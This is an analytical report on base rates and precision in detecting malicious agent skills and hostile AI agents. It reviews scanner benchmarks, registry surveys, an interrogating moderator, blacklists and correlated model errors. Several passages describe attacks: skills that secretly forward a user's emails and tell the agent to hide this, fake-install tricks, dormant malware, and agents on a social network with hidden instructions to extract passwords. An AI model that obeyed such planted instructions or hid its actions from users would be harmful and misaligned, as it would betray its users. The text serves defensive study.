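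A detector can raise many more false alarms when benign cases come from sources that weren't in its training data. In *SkillScreen*, Huang, Quan and colleagues (2026) trained a small language model to recognise malicious agent skills. A skill is a file of instructions, sometimes with scripts, that an agent loads to do a particular kind of task. The model flagged 3.3% of benign test skills from the same sources as its training data, but 36.0% of those from new sources. The detection rate hardly changed, at 95.6% and 97.3% respectively.

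These rates make it possible to separate the effect of too many attacks from the effect of familiar benign cases:

| Source of benign skills | Malicious skills | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar | 77% (as in the test set) | 99% |
| Familiar | 1% | 23% |
| Unfamiliar | 1% | 2.7% |

Lowering the base rate to 1% reduces precision from 99% to 23%, and switching to unfamiliar benign skills lowers it further to 2.7%. In practice, the researchers would run SkillScreen at a lower threshold, which catches 99% of malicious skills but also flags 22.6% of familiar benign skills and 50.5% of unfamiliar ones. They describe it as a first filter before human review, and calculate that its precision would be only 4.5% if 1% of skills were malicious, even with familiar sources.

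The test had only two unfamiliar sources of benign skills, so 36% is a poor prediction for a third. SkillScreen flagged all 90 benign skills from one of these sources, which made up nearly half of its false alarms. Harmless and malicious skills in that collection share a template and differ only in their commands. For example, a harmless skill might report free disk space, while a malicious one deletes files. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 read the commands and flagged none of the 90, but it missed more than half of the malicious skills in the whole test. Most of the other benign skills described security tools, so they mentioned many things that attackers do.

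Huang and colleagues think training on benign skills from more sources would help. This makes sense, since their detector worked well on kinds of attack that were missing from its training data. The logistic regression for hijacked agents had a similar problem. When Abbasi and colleagues tested it on a domain whose tools were all missing from its training data, its false positive rate rose from 12–32%, depending on the domain, to 50–72%.

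### No false alarms in 270 tries

The 90 skills that SkillScreen flagged come from a benchmark of 270 malicious skills and 270 benign ones. Bhardwaj (2026), in *Formal Analysis and Supply Chain Security for Agentic AI Skills*, built it to test SkillFortify, a program that analyses a skill's commands and code for dangerous behaviour without running them. SkillFortify flagged 250 of the malicious skills (92.6%) and none of the benign ones, so its precision on the benchmark was 100%.

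A detector can have a false positive rate well above zero and still raise no false alarms in a test of 270 benign skills. If it flags 1% of benign skills in the long run, it has a 6.6% chance (0.99^270) of flagging none of the 270.

Bhardwaj gives a 95% confidence interval for the false positive rate that runs from zero to 1.40%. It is a Wilson interval, which works better than the usual textbook method for proportions near zero. When there are no false alarms among n benign cases, its upper limit is:

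1.96² / (n + 1.96²) = 3.84 / (270 + 3.84) = 1.40%

The difference between 0% and 1.4% would hardly matter if half of all skills were malicious. But Bhardwaj cites a scan that confirmed 157 malicious skills among 98,380, a base rate of about 0.16%. At that rate, 10,000 skills would include 16 malicious ones, and SkillFortify would catch about 15. A false positive rate of 1.4% would add about 140 false alarms:

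precision = 0.0016 × 0.926 / (0.0016 × 0.926 + 0.9984 × 0.014) ≈ 0.096

The test is therefore compatible with a precision of about 10%, and also with one close to 100%. Adding more malicious skills to the test would not narrow this down, because they carry no information about the false positive rate. The next table shows how many benign skills a detector would have to get through without a single false alarm, at the same base rate and detection rate:

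| Benign skills tested, none flagged | Upper limit for the false positive rate | Precision at that limit |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3.7% | 3.9% |
| 270 | 1.4% | 9.6% |
| 2,600 | 0.15% | 50% |
| 23,300 | 0.016% | 90% |

The first row is the size of the test in which, according to Bhardwaj, a scanner from the security company Snyk raised no false alarms. As a rule of thumb, to be confident that at least half of a detector's alarms will be correct, a tester needs to see no false alarms in a set of benign cases whose size is about four divided by the base rate. If one agent in 1,000 is hostile, that is 4,000 benign agents.

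A false-alarm rate estimated from a small sample is uncertain when there are only a few false alarms, much as it is when there are none. The 32.0% precision of AlignmentCheck with Claude depends on 392 benign sessions, of which it flagged about 15. Some of those flags were refusals by Claude, which the monitor counts as flags. The 95% confidence interval for the precision runs from 20% to 59%, so the alerts could be mostly false or mostly correct. Abbasi and colleagues accounted for many sessions sharing the same task and therefore not being independent. Ignoring this could easily have made the interval too narrow.

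A confidence interval accounts only for random sampling error, and it assumes that the benign cases in the test resemble those in use. Bhardwaj generated the 270 benign skills to contain no malicious behaviour, and acknowledges that real ones would be a harder test because they routinely run programs and connect to the internet. Even 23,300 skills from the same generator would therefore be weak evidence about a real marketplace. The best filter Liu tested flagged none of 339 tool outputs in one benchmark and about 11 of 1,533 (0.7%) in the other. Even at 0.7%, most of the filter's alarms would be false if one tool output in 1,000 contained an attack.

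## How rare are hostile participants in open agent ecosystems, and how well are they found?

The best measurements of a real base rate for AI agents come from skills, the add-on instructions and scripts that agents load. Online registries list hundreds of thousands of skills, often without checking them first, and several teams have searched for malicious ones.

Unlike an agent, a skill does nothing until an agent reads its instructions and runs its scripts, often with all the access that the agent's user has. If a skill is malicious, the hostile party is whoever published it. A skill registry still has the base-rate problem, because strangers can join easily, most of them are harmless, and the hostile ones try to look like the rest. One malicious skill helps an agent write emails, but also contains instructions to secretly copy every message to an attacker and not mention this to the user.

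Skills should be easier to judge than agents because an investigator can read every line of a skill and run it repeatedly in a sandbox, an environment isolated from anything it could damage. An agent dealing with another agent usually sees only what the other says and does.

### From 98,380 skills to 157

Bhardwaj cited the base rate of 0.16% from *Do Not Mention This to the User*, by Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026). In January 2026, they collected 98,380 skills from two community registries, skills.rest and skillsmp. They began with static analysis, which examines a skill without running it. They used software to search for 14 suspicious patterns, such as a script that collects passwords, and a language model to look for instructions meant to manipulate the agent.

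The researchers then ran the 4,287 flagged skills in a sandbox that contained fake passwords and keys. They recorded whether a skill sent these anywhere, contacted undocumented addresses or did anything else suspicious within 60 seconds. Two of the researchers reviewed the 762 skills that did any of these things, and confirmed a skill as malicious only if both thought malice at least probable.

| Stage | Skills | Confirmed malicious | Share |
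|---|---|---|---|
| Collected from the registries | 98,380 | 157 | 0.16% |
| Flagged by static analysis | 4,287 | 157 | 3.7% |
| Suspicious when run | 762 | 157 | 20.6% |

Static analysis therefore had a precision of 3.7%. Running the flagged skills in a sandbox raised it to 20.6%, meaning that reviewers confirmed only about one in five of those that behaved suspiciously. Most of the others were harmless security tools, such as password managers and programs for testing a network's defences.

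The paper also gives a precision for static analysis alone, using a different tool, Cisco's Skill Scanner. That precision is at most 1.1%, even assuming the tool missed nothing. The scanner matches fixed text patterns regardless of the text's purpose. It flagged a standard Python function for preparing text searches, and documentation on how to log in to a service.

Liu and colleagues report 99.6% precision for their full method, but they measured it on a test set that was half malicious, with benign skills that static analysis had not flagged. The 20.6% figure better reflects how the automatic stages perform on a real registry.

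The count of 157 malicious skills is a minimum, because the method missed any that static analysis did not flag or that did nothing harmful in the sandbox. To learn about the second group, two researchers read a random tenth of the 4,130 skills that static analysis had flagged but nobody had confirmed as malicious. They classified 93.2% as dormant malware, which waits for a condition such as a certain date or machine before it acts. They classified another 1.9% as attacks that needed several sessions to work, and the remaining 4.9% as legitimate security tools.

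If those judgments are right, the registries held about 4,100 malicious skills. The base rate would then be 4.2% instead of 0.16%, and the precision of static analysis would be 95% instead of 3.7%.

That conclusion rests on weak evidence, two people's reading of code that did no harm when it ran. Elsewhere, the paper says that the number of dormant threats is unknown. The registries removed all 157 confirmed skills after the researchers reported them, which gives some independent support for those verdicts, but not for the verdicts on dormant code. The 0.16% is best understood as the share of skills that the researchers observed behaving maliciously.

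### Why published rates run from 0.16% to 46.8%

Some marketplaces scan the skills they list and show users the results. *Context Matters* (Holzbauer, Schmidt and colleagues, 2026) reports that in March 2026 these scanners rated 46.8% of skills on ClawHub as suspicious, 23% on Skills.sh and 6% on SkillsDirectory. The scanners rarely agree. Five scanners had all examined the same 27,111 skills on Skills.sh. Of these, 8,402 were flagged by at least one scanner, 6,032 by only one, and 33 by all five.

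Holzbauer and colleagues suspected that many of the alarms were false because scanners check each skill in isolation. Most skills sit in a repository, a project folder on the code-hosting site GitHub, and the rest of the project may explain why a skill needs passwords or network access. They drew a random sample of 3,000 skill–repository pairs from the skills that both Cisco's scanner and a language model had flagged as risky, and were able to download 2,887 of them. A language model then compared each skill with its project's documentation and code, and only 15 pairs (0.52%) remained suspicious.

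This is 0.52% of the flagged pairs, not of all skills. If the context check was right, nearly all of these alarms were false, even though two detectors had agreed on each one. But the check left out ClawHub, the marketplace with the highest share of flagged skills, because ClawHub's skills have no GitHub project to compare them with.

The check could also miss well-disguised attacks, because it used only short extracts from each project and an attacker can write a project to match a malicious skill. Liu and colleagues found a copy of a legitimate presentation skill with three added lines that uploaded the user's files elsewhere. Such a copy would probably match its documentation closely. Two reviewers judged all 18 of the flagged repositories they examined to be benign, but with a sample that small, more than one in six flagged repositories could still be malicious.

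*Beyond Maliciousness* (Pandey, Singh and colleagues, October 2026) reports a much higher base rate. In July and August 2026, a language model read every file in 6,309 listings from skillsmp and ClawHub and scored each listing for malicious intent. It rated 206 listings malicious and another 132 suspicious, together 5.4% of the total.

These are a model's verdicts, and the study doesn't report their precision because people were still reviewing the flagged listings. About a third of the listings with any sign of a threat contained tools for attacking computers, which both criminals and legitimate security testers use. When the researchers scanned 89 listings again, only 84% got the same verdict, and they estimate that a second scan would flag about 2% of the 5,971 listings rated benign. That is about 120 listings, more than a third of the number flagged the first time, so a fair part of the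 5.4% could be noise.

The study has better evidence that it missed few threats. The researchers read every file of 140 randomly chosen listings that the model had rated benign and found none malicious. This implies that at most about 2.1% of benign-rated listings are threats.

The security company Snyk provides another estimate, in Beurer-Kellner, Kudrinskii and colleagues (2026), *Exploring the Emerging Threats of the Agent Skill Ecosystem*. Its scanner found at least one critical problem in 534 of 3,984 ClawHub skills. Staff confirmed by hand that 76 skills were malicious, but did not have time to check everything the scanner had flagged. The estimates compare as follows:

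| Skills examined | What counts as hostile | Share |
|---|---|---|
| skills.rest and skillsmp, January 2026 | Malicious when run, and confirmed by two reviewers | 0.16% |
| The same skills | Those, plus dormant malware and missed attacks, scaled up from a sample | 4.2% |
| ClawHub, February 2026 | Confirmed by hand, with some flagged skills unchecked | 1.9% |
| The same skills | At least one critical warning | 13.4% |
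| skillsmp and ClawHub, July–August 2026 | Rated malicious by a model | 3.3% |
| The same skills | Rated malicious or suspicious by a model | 5.4% |
| ClawHub, March 2026 | Rated suspicious by the marketplace's scanners | 46.8% |

Much of the spread in these rates comes from how "hostile" is defined. Applied to the same skills, a broader definition raises the rate sevenfold in Snyk's data and 26-fold in Liu and colleagues' data.

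The choice of marketplace also matters, but it can't explain the largest gaps between the reported rates. Of two studies that covered skillsmp, one confirmed that 0.19% of its skills were malicious, while the later one found some sign of a threat in 6.6% of the listings it sampled, about 35 times the rate. That sample consisted mostly of moderately popular skills and left out the best known and the unused, which may have affected the result.

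Some of the difference could also be a real increase between January and August, since skillsmp was growing very fast, but these studies can't confirm an increase because they used different methods. A base rate between about 0.2% and 5% seems plausible for skills published to do harm. The marketplaces' figures are far too high to use as base rates because they count every alarm as a hostile skill.

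### What a scanner's alarm is worth at these rates

Guo, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *MalSkillBench*, tested nine skill scanners, some of them in more than one configuration, on 3,944 malicious and 4,000 benign skills. The researchers had generated most of the malicious skills by hiding known kinds of attack in legitimate ones, and kept only those whose attack worked in a sandbox. The benign skills were the most downloaded on ClawHub. The last two columns apply six of the results to a low and a high estimate of the base rate:

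| Scanner | Detection rate | False positive rate | Precision at 0.16% | Precision at 5.4% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentry, with a language model | 98.4% | 23.4% | 0.7% | 19% |
| Cisco, with a language model | 92.7% | 36.6% | 0.4% | 13% |
| AI-Infra-Guard | 86.6% | 15.5% | 0.9% | 24% |
| Cisco, fixed rules only | 35.6% | 9.6% | 0.6% | 17% |
| Snyk Agent Scan | 28.7% | 2.1% | 2.2% | 44% |
| VirusTotal | 21.6% | 0.1% | 26% | 92% |

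Sentry's scanner had the best F1 score in the test, but if 0.16% of skills are malicious, a user would have to investigate about 150 of its alarms to find one malicious skill. At the higher base rate, the user would have to investigate about five. The three scanners with the highest detection rates all have precision below 1% at the lower base rate, and none exceeds 24% at the higher one.

VirusTotal, a Google service that passes files to many antivirus programs, looks far more precise than the rest, but the test favored it. The benign skills had already passed ClawHub's security screening, which includes VirusTotal, so benign skills that VirusTotal had wrongly flagged were less likely to be in the test. Holzbauer and colleagues report that VirusTotal flagged 36.2% of the 12,213 ClawHub skills for which it had a result. Unless ClawHub runs it very differently, its false positive rate on ordinary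 skills must be far above 0.1%.

Snyk reports that its detectors for critical problems caught 90–100% of the malicious skills that its staff had confirmed. But the staff had found those skills by checking what the detectors flagged, so a high detection rate was almost guaranteed. Guo and colleagues tested Snyk's scanner, possibly in a different version, on a much wider range of attacks and measured a detection rate of 28.7%.

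Detection rates also depend heavily on which malicious skills are in the test. VirusTotal's rate differs by up to 66 percentage points between subsets of the benchmark, and VirusTotal moves from near the bottom of the ranking to the top when the test includes only malicious skills found in real registries. The benchmark has 703 of these, and 86% use the same trick, which is to include instructions for the agent or its user to install a fake program before the skill will work, so a scanner can score well on them by recognising that trick alone.

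### Counting skills or publishers

The 703 skills are so alike because few people made them. They came from 50 accounts, two of which published 81% of them. *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes an even larger campaign that hit ClawHub in early 2026. By 5 February, the security firm Antiy had traced at least 1,184 malicious skills to twelve accounts, one of which had published 677. Publishing a skill on ClawHub required only a text file and an account more than a week old.

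The base rate can therefore be very different for skills and for publishers. Suppose a marketplace holds those 1,184 skills and 17,000 benign ones, which would make it about as large as ClawHub was in March 2026. Suppose also that benign publishers have 1.7 skills each, the average for all publishers in the ClawHub sample of Pandey and colleagues. The last column applies the detector from the 10,000-agent example, with a detection rate of 99% and a false positive rate of 1%:

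| One case is | Hostile | Benign | Base rate | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A skill | 1,184 | 17,000 | 6.5% | 87% |
| A publisher | 12 | 10,000 | 0.12% | 11% |

Both base rates are correct, but they apply to different choices. An agent that installs a random skill has a 6.5% chance of getting a malicious one, while an agent that picks a random publisher has only a 0.12% chance of dealing with an attacker. Using the 6.5% rate to judge an alarm about a publisher would make the alarm seem about eight times as reliable as it is.

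A real detector would flag benign publishers more often than benign skills, just as it would flag Axelsson's users more often than single events. On Skills.sh, 19% of skills had a flag from at least one scanner, but 46% of repositories contained at least one flagged skill. Among repositories with more than 1,000 installations, the figure was 61%.

Hostile publishers can make up a larger share of publishers than hostile skills do of skills. In the study by Liu and colleagues, one publisher produced 85 of the 157 malicious skills, imitating a different brand in each, so at most 73 publishers were behind all 157. The full collection came from 11,246 repositories, with nearly nine skills each on average. If each publisher had one repository, up to 0.65% of publishers were hostile, about four times the rate for skills. Without the publisher of the 85 skills, the rate for skills would fall from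 0.16% to 0.07%.

The ClawHub campaign shows how hard it can be to calculate a base rate from two sources. Snyk counted 3,984 skills that ClawHub had ever hosted by 3 February. Dividing Antiy's count of 1,184 malicious skills by that total gives a malicious share of 30%, but Snyk's scanner gave a critical warning to only 13.4%. The two firms probably counted different things. Snyk counted each skill once, however many versions it had, while Antiy may have counted some more than once.

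A third possibility is to count installations. In July 2026, a malicious skill on Skills.sh accumulated more than 1.7 million installations before the hosting platforms removed it. It would count as one item in any survey of skills, but it may have reached more users than all the skills in the earlier campaign. For someone worried about users, the relevant base rate is the share of installations that are malicious, which is hard to measure because attackers inflate installation counts to make their skills look popular.

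### Questioning agents on a social network

On Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, agents post and comment under instructions from their human owners. The platform can't see these instructions, so an agent may write harmless-looking posts while trying to get passwords out of other agents or steer them towards a product. In *Moderation by Interrogation*, Al-Lawati, Wang and colleagues (2026) built a moderator called Bot-Mod that tries to uncover such motives by questioning the agent.

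Bot-Mod distinguishes genuine participation from four malicious intents: disguised advertising, pushing a political or ideological agenda, extracting information or actions from others, and spam. A language model first reads the agent's post and gives each of the five intents a starting probability. Bot-Mod then asks up to three fixed questions and updates the probabilities after each answer.

A simpler moderator might ask a language model whether an answer sounds innocent, but a deceptive agent can easily write one that does. Bot-Mod instead has the model imagine an agent with each of the five intents, and calculates how likely each of them would be to give that exact answer. Some imagined agents find almost any answer more likely than others do, so Bot-Mod subtracts the score that a typical answer to the same question would get. In outline, the update is:

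new weight of an intent = old weight × exp[β × (score of this answer − score of a typical answer)]

The scores are logarithms of probabilities, and β controls how strongly each answer counts. Rescaling the five weights to sum to 1 turns them back into probabilities. This is Bayes' theorem with a weaker likelihood. Bot-Mod stops early if the answers are already conclusive.

Al-Lawati and colleagues tested Bot-Mod on a simulated version of Moltbook. They gave hidden instructions to agents built on three language models and had them post in settings taken from seven real Moltbook communities. Bot-Mod's composite F1 score was 0.736, and 0.684 on cases unlike its training data. The best competing methods scored noticeably lower.

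These scores would not carry over to a network where malicious agents are rare. Consider a moderator that catches 67% of malicious agents and wrongly flags 9% of benign ones. In a test where 43% of the agents are malicious, its F1 score would be about 0.75, in the same region as Bot-Mod's. Its precision would vary with the base rate as follows:

| Malicious agents | Precision |
|---|---|
| 43% | 85% |
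| 10% | 45% |
| 1% | 7% |

At a base rate of 1%, its F1 score would also fall to about 0.13.

Bot-Mod starts from explicit probabilities, so it could in principle account for a low base rate of malicious agents, but the researchers calibrated those probabilities on their training data. If half of the training agents were malicious and only 1% of the agents on a live network are, the starting odds of malice are 99 times too high. An agent that Bot-Mod scored as 90% likely to be malicious would then be about 8% likely to be malicious. Anyone who knows the live base rate can easily correct the odds.

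The 1% here is an assumption, and the true rate depends on how "hostile" is defined, as it does for skills. Spam and disguised advertising may be common on a network like Moltbook even if very few agents are trying to steal passwords. Al-Lawati and colleagues had a language model label a sample of real Moltbook posts and had people review the labels. They used the results to choose categories, not to estimate how many agents belong in each, and the share of malicious agents in their test reflects how they built it.

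Measuring the base rate on a live network would be difficult even with access to every post. Researchers running a simulation know each agent's intent because they wrote its instructions, but an outside investigator studying a real network would have to infer intent with a detector, and an inaccurate detector is poor at measuring something rare. The moderator in the table would flag 9.0% of agents if none were malicious, and 9.6% if 1% were. An error of 0.6 percentage points in its estimated false positive rate could therefore hide all the malicious agents, or suggest that 1% were malicious when none were.

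## What follows for an agent that meets many counterparts?

An agent in an open marketplace has no security team to sort its alarms, so it must decide for itself whether to deal with each counterpart it screens. Its counterparts also screen it. Over many meetings, even a 1% false positive rate makes false alarms almost certain, and some of them will be about the agent itself.

### False alarms over many meetings

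An agent that wrongly flags 1% of benign counterparts should expect ten false alarms by the time it has met 1,000 of them. If its errors are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm among n benign counterparts, with a false positive rate of F, is:

1 − (1 − F)^n

With F at 1%, this passes 50% at 69 counterparts and reaches 99.996% at 1,000.

If one agent in 1,000 is hostile, an agent that meets 1,000 counterparts at random will meet one hostile agent on average. About 37% of such agents will meet none, and all of their roughly ten alarms will be false. An agent that counted each alarm as a hostile encounter would conclude that 1.1% of its counterparts were hostile, 11 times the true share.

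*The Probabilistic Foundations of Surveillance Failure* (Pollanen, 2025) applies the same formula to the surveillance of whole populations and shows how easily the false positive rate can grow. In its example, a system checks people for 1,000 attributes, each of which 0.5% of innocent people have, and flags anyone with at least 15. The chance that an innocent person matches 15 attributes chosen in advance is about 3 in 10^35. But the system counts any 15 matches, and the average innocent person already has five, so the false positive rate is 0.0226%, or about 226 people in a city of a million. An agent that looks for many small warning signs faces the same problem. If its developers doubled the signs from 1,000 to 2,000 but left the threshold at 15, the false positive rate would rise to about 8%.

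Pollanen assumes that errors are independent. He adds that events affecting many people at once, such as large gatherings, would make at least one false alert even more likely. That can be true if the event raises each person's chance of an alert. But if each person's chance stays the same and the errors cluster, at least one false alert becomes less likely. For example, a detector that flags everyone on one day in 100 and nobody on the other 99 still has a 1% false positive rate, but most days pass without a false alarm.

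When two benign agents screen each other, either can wrongly flag the other. At a 1% false-positive rate, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.99², or about 2%. If a deal needs both sides to agree, about one in 50 deals between benign agents will fail for this reason. Ten benign agents who all screen one another make 90 judgments, which gives about a 60% chance of at least one false alarm.

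If 10,000 agents, ten of them hostile, each meet 100 others, there are 500,000 meetings. At most 1,000 of these involve a hostile agent, while in about 10,000, both agents are benign and at least one raises a false alarm.

### Blacklists

These agents could pool their alarms in a shared blacklist and refuse to deal with anyone on it. Suppose each agent's 100 partners all use the detector from the first example, which flags 99% of hostile agents and 1% of benign ones. The number of benign agents on the list then depends on how many reports it takes to get listed, and on whether the partners make the same mistakes:

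| Reports needed | Benign agents listed if errors are independent | Precision | Benign agents listed if all partners err alike | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6,333 | 0.2% | 100 | 9% |
| 2 | 2,640 | 0.4% | 100 | 9% |
| 3 | 793 | 1.2% | 100 | 9% |
| 5 | 34 | 23% | 100 | 9% |
| 10 | Almost none | Nearly 100% | 100 | 9% |

If errors are independent, about 63% of benign agents have at least one false report against them, 26% have two or more, and 8% have three or more. If one report were enough to put an agent on the list, the list would exclude 6,333 benign agents to keep out ten hostile ones. Most benign agents would then lose all of their partners, whereas without the list a benign agent would lose about one partner in 100 to false alarms.

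Requiring ten reports makes the list almost perfect, because each hostile agent has about 99 reports against it and hardly any benign agent has ten. Pooling reports can therefore turn a detector with 9% precision into an excellent one, as long as the partners' errors are independent.

If all partners err alike, they all flag the same 100 or so benign agents, and no threshold on the number of reports can separate these from the hostile ones. A hundred reports then give no more information than one. The total number of false alarms is about 10,000 whether errors are shared or independent, but shared errors all fall on the same 100 agents, and nobody will deal with them. Shared errors exclude far fewer benign agents than independent ones if one report is enough to list an agent, but more if it takes five or ten.

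A fixed number of reports is also unfair to busy agents. A benign agent with 500 partners has an 88% chance of at least three false reports. The list should therefore also record how many partners met the agent and raised no alarm. With this detector, each alarm multiplies the odds of hostility by 99 and each silence divides them by 99, so if errors are independent:

odds of hostility = (1/999) × 99^(alarms − silences)

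If an agent has had only two partners and both flagged it, it is 91% likely to be hostile. If two more partners don't flag it, the probability falls back to 0.1%. An agent flagged by three of 100 partners is almost certainly benign, but a list that records only flags might exclude it.

This formula assumes that a hostile agent behaves the same way towards everyone. An agent that attacked five of its 100 partners and treated the rest well would collect only about six reports, so it would stay off a ten-report list and the formula would rate it benign. A report of theft should therefore count for much more than a report of suspicion, because benign agents rarely prompt reports of theft.

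Reports may not be separate judgments. If agents refuse a counterpart because it is on the list, and the list records each refusal as a new report, one partner's mistake can look like dozens of separate judgments. Hostile agents could also file false reports together.

### Do different models make the same mistakes?

Thousands of agents may run on the same language model. If one of them misreads a counterpart's message, others with similar instructions will probably misread the same message in the same way. The filter that rated "Password updated." as certain to be an attack would presumably do so for every agent that used it. It is less clear whether agents built on different models make different mistakes.

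*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of over 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had chosen among the wrong answers at random. On another set, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company or with the same architecture agreed more often. So did more accurate models, even when their companies and architectures differed, which suggests that agents may lose some independence as they switch to better models.

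Shared mistakes make voting much less useful. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that a majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. Fifteen models that were each right 70% of the time would reach 95% by majority vote if their errors were independent. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one model was right, but a vote can't show which model to trust.

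These studies mostly measure whether models choose the same wrong answer. But a choice between hostile and benign has only one wrong answer, so the relevant measure is how often the second agent errs when the first does. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) comes closer to measuring this. It compared probability forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions and found an average correlation of 0.77 between their errors. It gives 0.1 to 0.3 as typical for human forecasters, and concludes that consulting all three models is only slightly more informative than consulting one. But some of the correlation may come from the events themselves, since an unlikely outcome produces a large error for every sensible forecaster.

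If the false alarms of two agents have a correlation of r, the second agent wrongly flags a share F + r × (1 − F) of the benign counterparts that the first wrongly flagged. The next table shows how much a second alarm is worth, assuming the second agent still catches 99% of the hostile agents that the first one caught:

| Correlation between false alarms | Second agent repeats a false alarm | Precision when both raise an alarm |
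|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 91% |
| 0.1 | 11% | 47% |
| 0.3 | 31% | 24% |
| 0.77 | 77% | 11% |
| 1 | 100% | 9% |

Even the modest correlations typical of human forecasters remove much of the value of a second opinion, and a correlation of 0.77 removes nearly all of it. That figure comes from forecasting, though, and judgments of hostility could be much more or less correlated.

Kim and colleagues also simulated how shared judgments affect the people being judged. In their simulation, 20 firms each used a randomly chosen language model to rank job applicants, then interviewed the top quarter. If the rankings had been random, only 0.3% of applicants would have had no interview at all. With language models, about 20% had none. An applicant whom one firm rejects therefore has much less of a second chance elsewhere than the number of firms suggests. This doesn't show that the models treated those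 applicants unfairly, because all the firms had the same job description, so perfectly accurate rankings would have been identical and would have left 75% without an interview. A benign agent that one counterpart wrongly flags could likewise have less of a second chance with others.

Asking another model to check an alarm has a similar weakness. When Kim and colleagues used one model to grade others, it overrated those less accurate than itself because it marked a wrong answer correct whenever it had made the same mistake.

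Detectors that work in different ways can disagree widely, as the five scanners on Skills.sh did. A second agent is therefore probably more useful if it checks different evidence, such as a counterpart's past transactions, than if it reads the same message with a different model.

### Hostile agents and hostile encounters

So far, hostile agents have made as many contacts as benign ones. In practice, a fraudster or spammer may contact far more. If 0.1% of agents are hostile and each makes 50 times as many contacts as a benign agent, the hostile share of encounters is:

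(0.001 × 50) / (0.001 × 50 + 0.999 × 1) = 4.8%

An agent judging the counterpart in front of it should use the share of encounters as its base rate. This makes a large difference to how far it can trust the same detector:

| Contacts per hostile agent, compared with a benign one | Hostile share of encounters | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| One-tenth as many | 0.01% | 1% |
| The same | 0.1% | 9% |
| 10 times as many | 1.0% | 50% |
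| 50 times as many | 4.8% | 83% |

It therefore matters who initiated contact. Suppose hostile agents approach others 50 times as often as benign agents do. An alarm about a stranger who approached the agent is then 83% likely to be correct, compared with only 9% if the agent picked the stranger at random from a directory, where hostile agents are no more common than in the population.

An agent that took the 4.8% of encounters that are hostile as the share of agents that are hostile would overestimate their number 48-fold. In this example, blocking the ten hostile agents out of 10,000 would remove nearly 5% of all encounters, so a reliable blacklist would be very worthwhile, at least until the hostile agents return under new names. Heavy activity does not prove hostility, since search engines and other popular services also make many contacts.

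### Honeybee guards

Animals that have to recognise intruders face the same problem. Honeybees rob other colonies' honey, so guards at the hive entrance compare each arriving bee's smell with their own colony's. Because the smells of nestmates and intruders overlap, the guards inevitably turn away some nestmates and admit some intruders.

In 1989, the biologist H. Kern Reeve modelled how different an arrival should be before a guard rejects it. Scharf, Suarez and colleagues (2020), in *The evolution of conspecific acceptance threshold models*, explain that the best threshold depends on how often the guard meets each kind of arrival and how much harm each kind of error does. The base rate in Reeve's model is also a share of encounters. As with reporting a rare target in a visual search, the rarer intruders are, the stronger the evidence a guard should need before it rejects a bee.

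Under the model, guards should admit fewer bees when intruders are common. Downs and Ratnieks (2000), in *Adaptive shifts in honey bee (Apis mellifera L.) guarding behavior*, observed this over several weeks. When nectar was scarce and robbing was common, guards admitted 80% of nestmates and 25% of bees from other colonies. As nectar became plentiful and robbing declined, they admitted more bees, and eventually all of them. But admitting an intruder also became less harmful over the same period, so the guards may have been responding to that instead.

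Couvillon, Robinson and colleagues (2008), in *En garde*, separated the two by causing the robbing themselves. In October, when little nectar was available, they put sugar syrup at the entrance of one hive in Sheffield. Its foragers came out to search the area and began robbing five hives a few metres away. Before and after the robbing started, the researchers placed bees at the entrances of those five hives, 960 bees in all, and watched the guards for three minutes each time:

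| | Before robbing | From 15 minutes after |
|---|---|---|
| Nestmates admitted | 74% | 52% |
| Bees from other colonies admitted | 59% | 30% |

If a rejection counts as an alarm, the guards' detection rate rose from 41% to 70% and their false positive rate from 26% to 48%. The likelihood ratio hardly changed, from 1.6 to 1.5. The guards had become more likely to reject but no better at telling intruders from nestmates. The average number of guards rose only from 1.9 to 2.3, so most of the change came from individual guards becoming stricter.

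The guards treated bees from the robbing hive the same as bees from another hive that the researchers had not induced to rob. They may have been unable to tell the two groups apart, or it may be better to be stricter with all arrivals during robbing. Couvillon and colleagues suspected that guards use alarm pheromones to warn one another, but a follow-up study by Couvillon, Barton and colleagues, *Alarm pheromones do not mediate rapid shifts in honey bee guard acceptance*, ruled this out as the cause of the shift in acceptance.

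Support for Reeve's predictions extends beyond bees. Scharf and colleagues found 45 papers that had directly tested the predictions, and about 80% agreed with them while 9% disagreed. Reeve co-wrote the review, which was not a formal meta-analysis. One exception is a paper wasp whose nests are parasitised by a related species. The predictions imply that it should become stricter towards intruders, but it made more errors of both kinds, accepting intruders and rejecting nestmates, possibly because the parasites interfere with its ability to recognise nestmates.

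Scharf and colleagues also suggest that an animal may revise its threshold after every encounter, so that a chance run of intruders makes it stricter. An agent that did this using its own alarms could become more suspicious because of false ones. If it treated all 11 alarms from its 1,000 meetings as correct, it would estimate the hostile share at 1.1% and think its next alarm was 52% likely to be correct, when the true figure is 9%. If it then accepted weaker evidence of hostility, it would raise more false alarms and increase its estimate again. To avoid this, the agent should subtract the ten false alarms it expects before updating its estimate.

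### How a false alarm can start a fight

A false alarm can also make a benign counterpart behave in a hostile way. Game theorists study this with the repeated prisoner's dilemma, in which two players choose each round whether to cooperate or defect. In *Equal Pay for all Prisoners / The Logic of Contrition* (Boerlijst, Nowak and Sigmund, 1997), each player gets 3 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other gets nothing.

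A strategy called tit-for-tat cooperates in the first round and then copies the other player's last move. Suppose two agents, Ann and Bob, both play this way and have been cooperating when Ann wrongly thinks that Bob has defected. She defects in the next round. This looks unprovoked to Bob, so he defects in the round after that. By then Ann has seen Bob cooperate and has gone back to cooperating, so his defection looks unprovoked to her. They keep taking turns defecting until another mistake either restores cooperation or leads both to defect every round.

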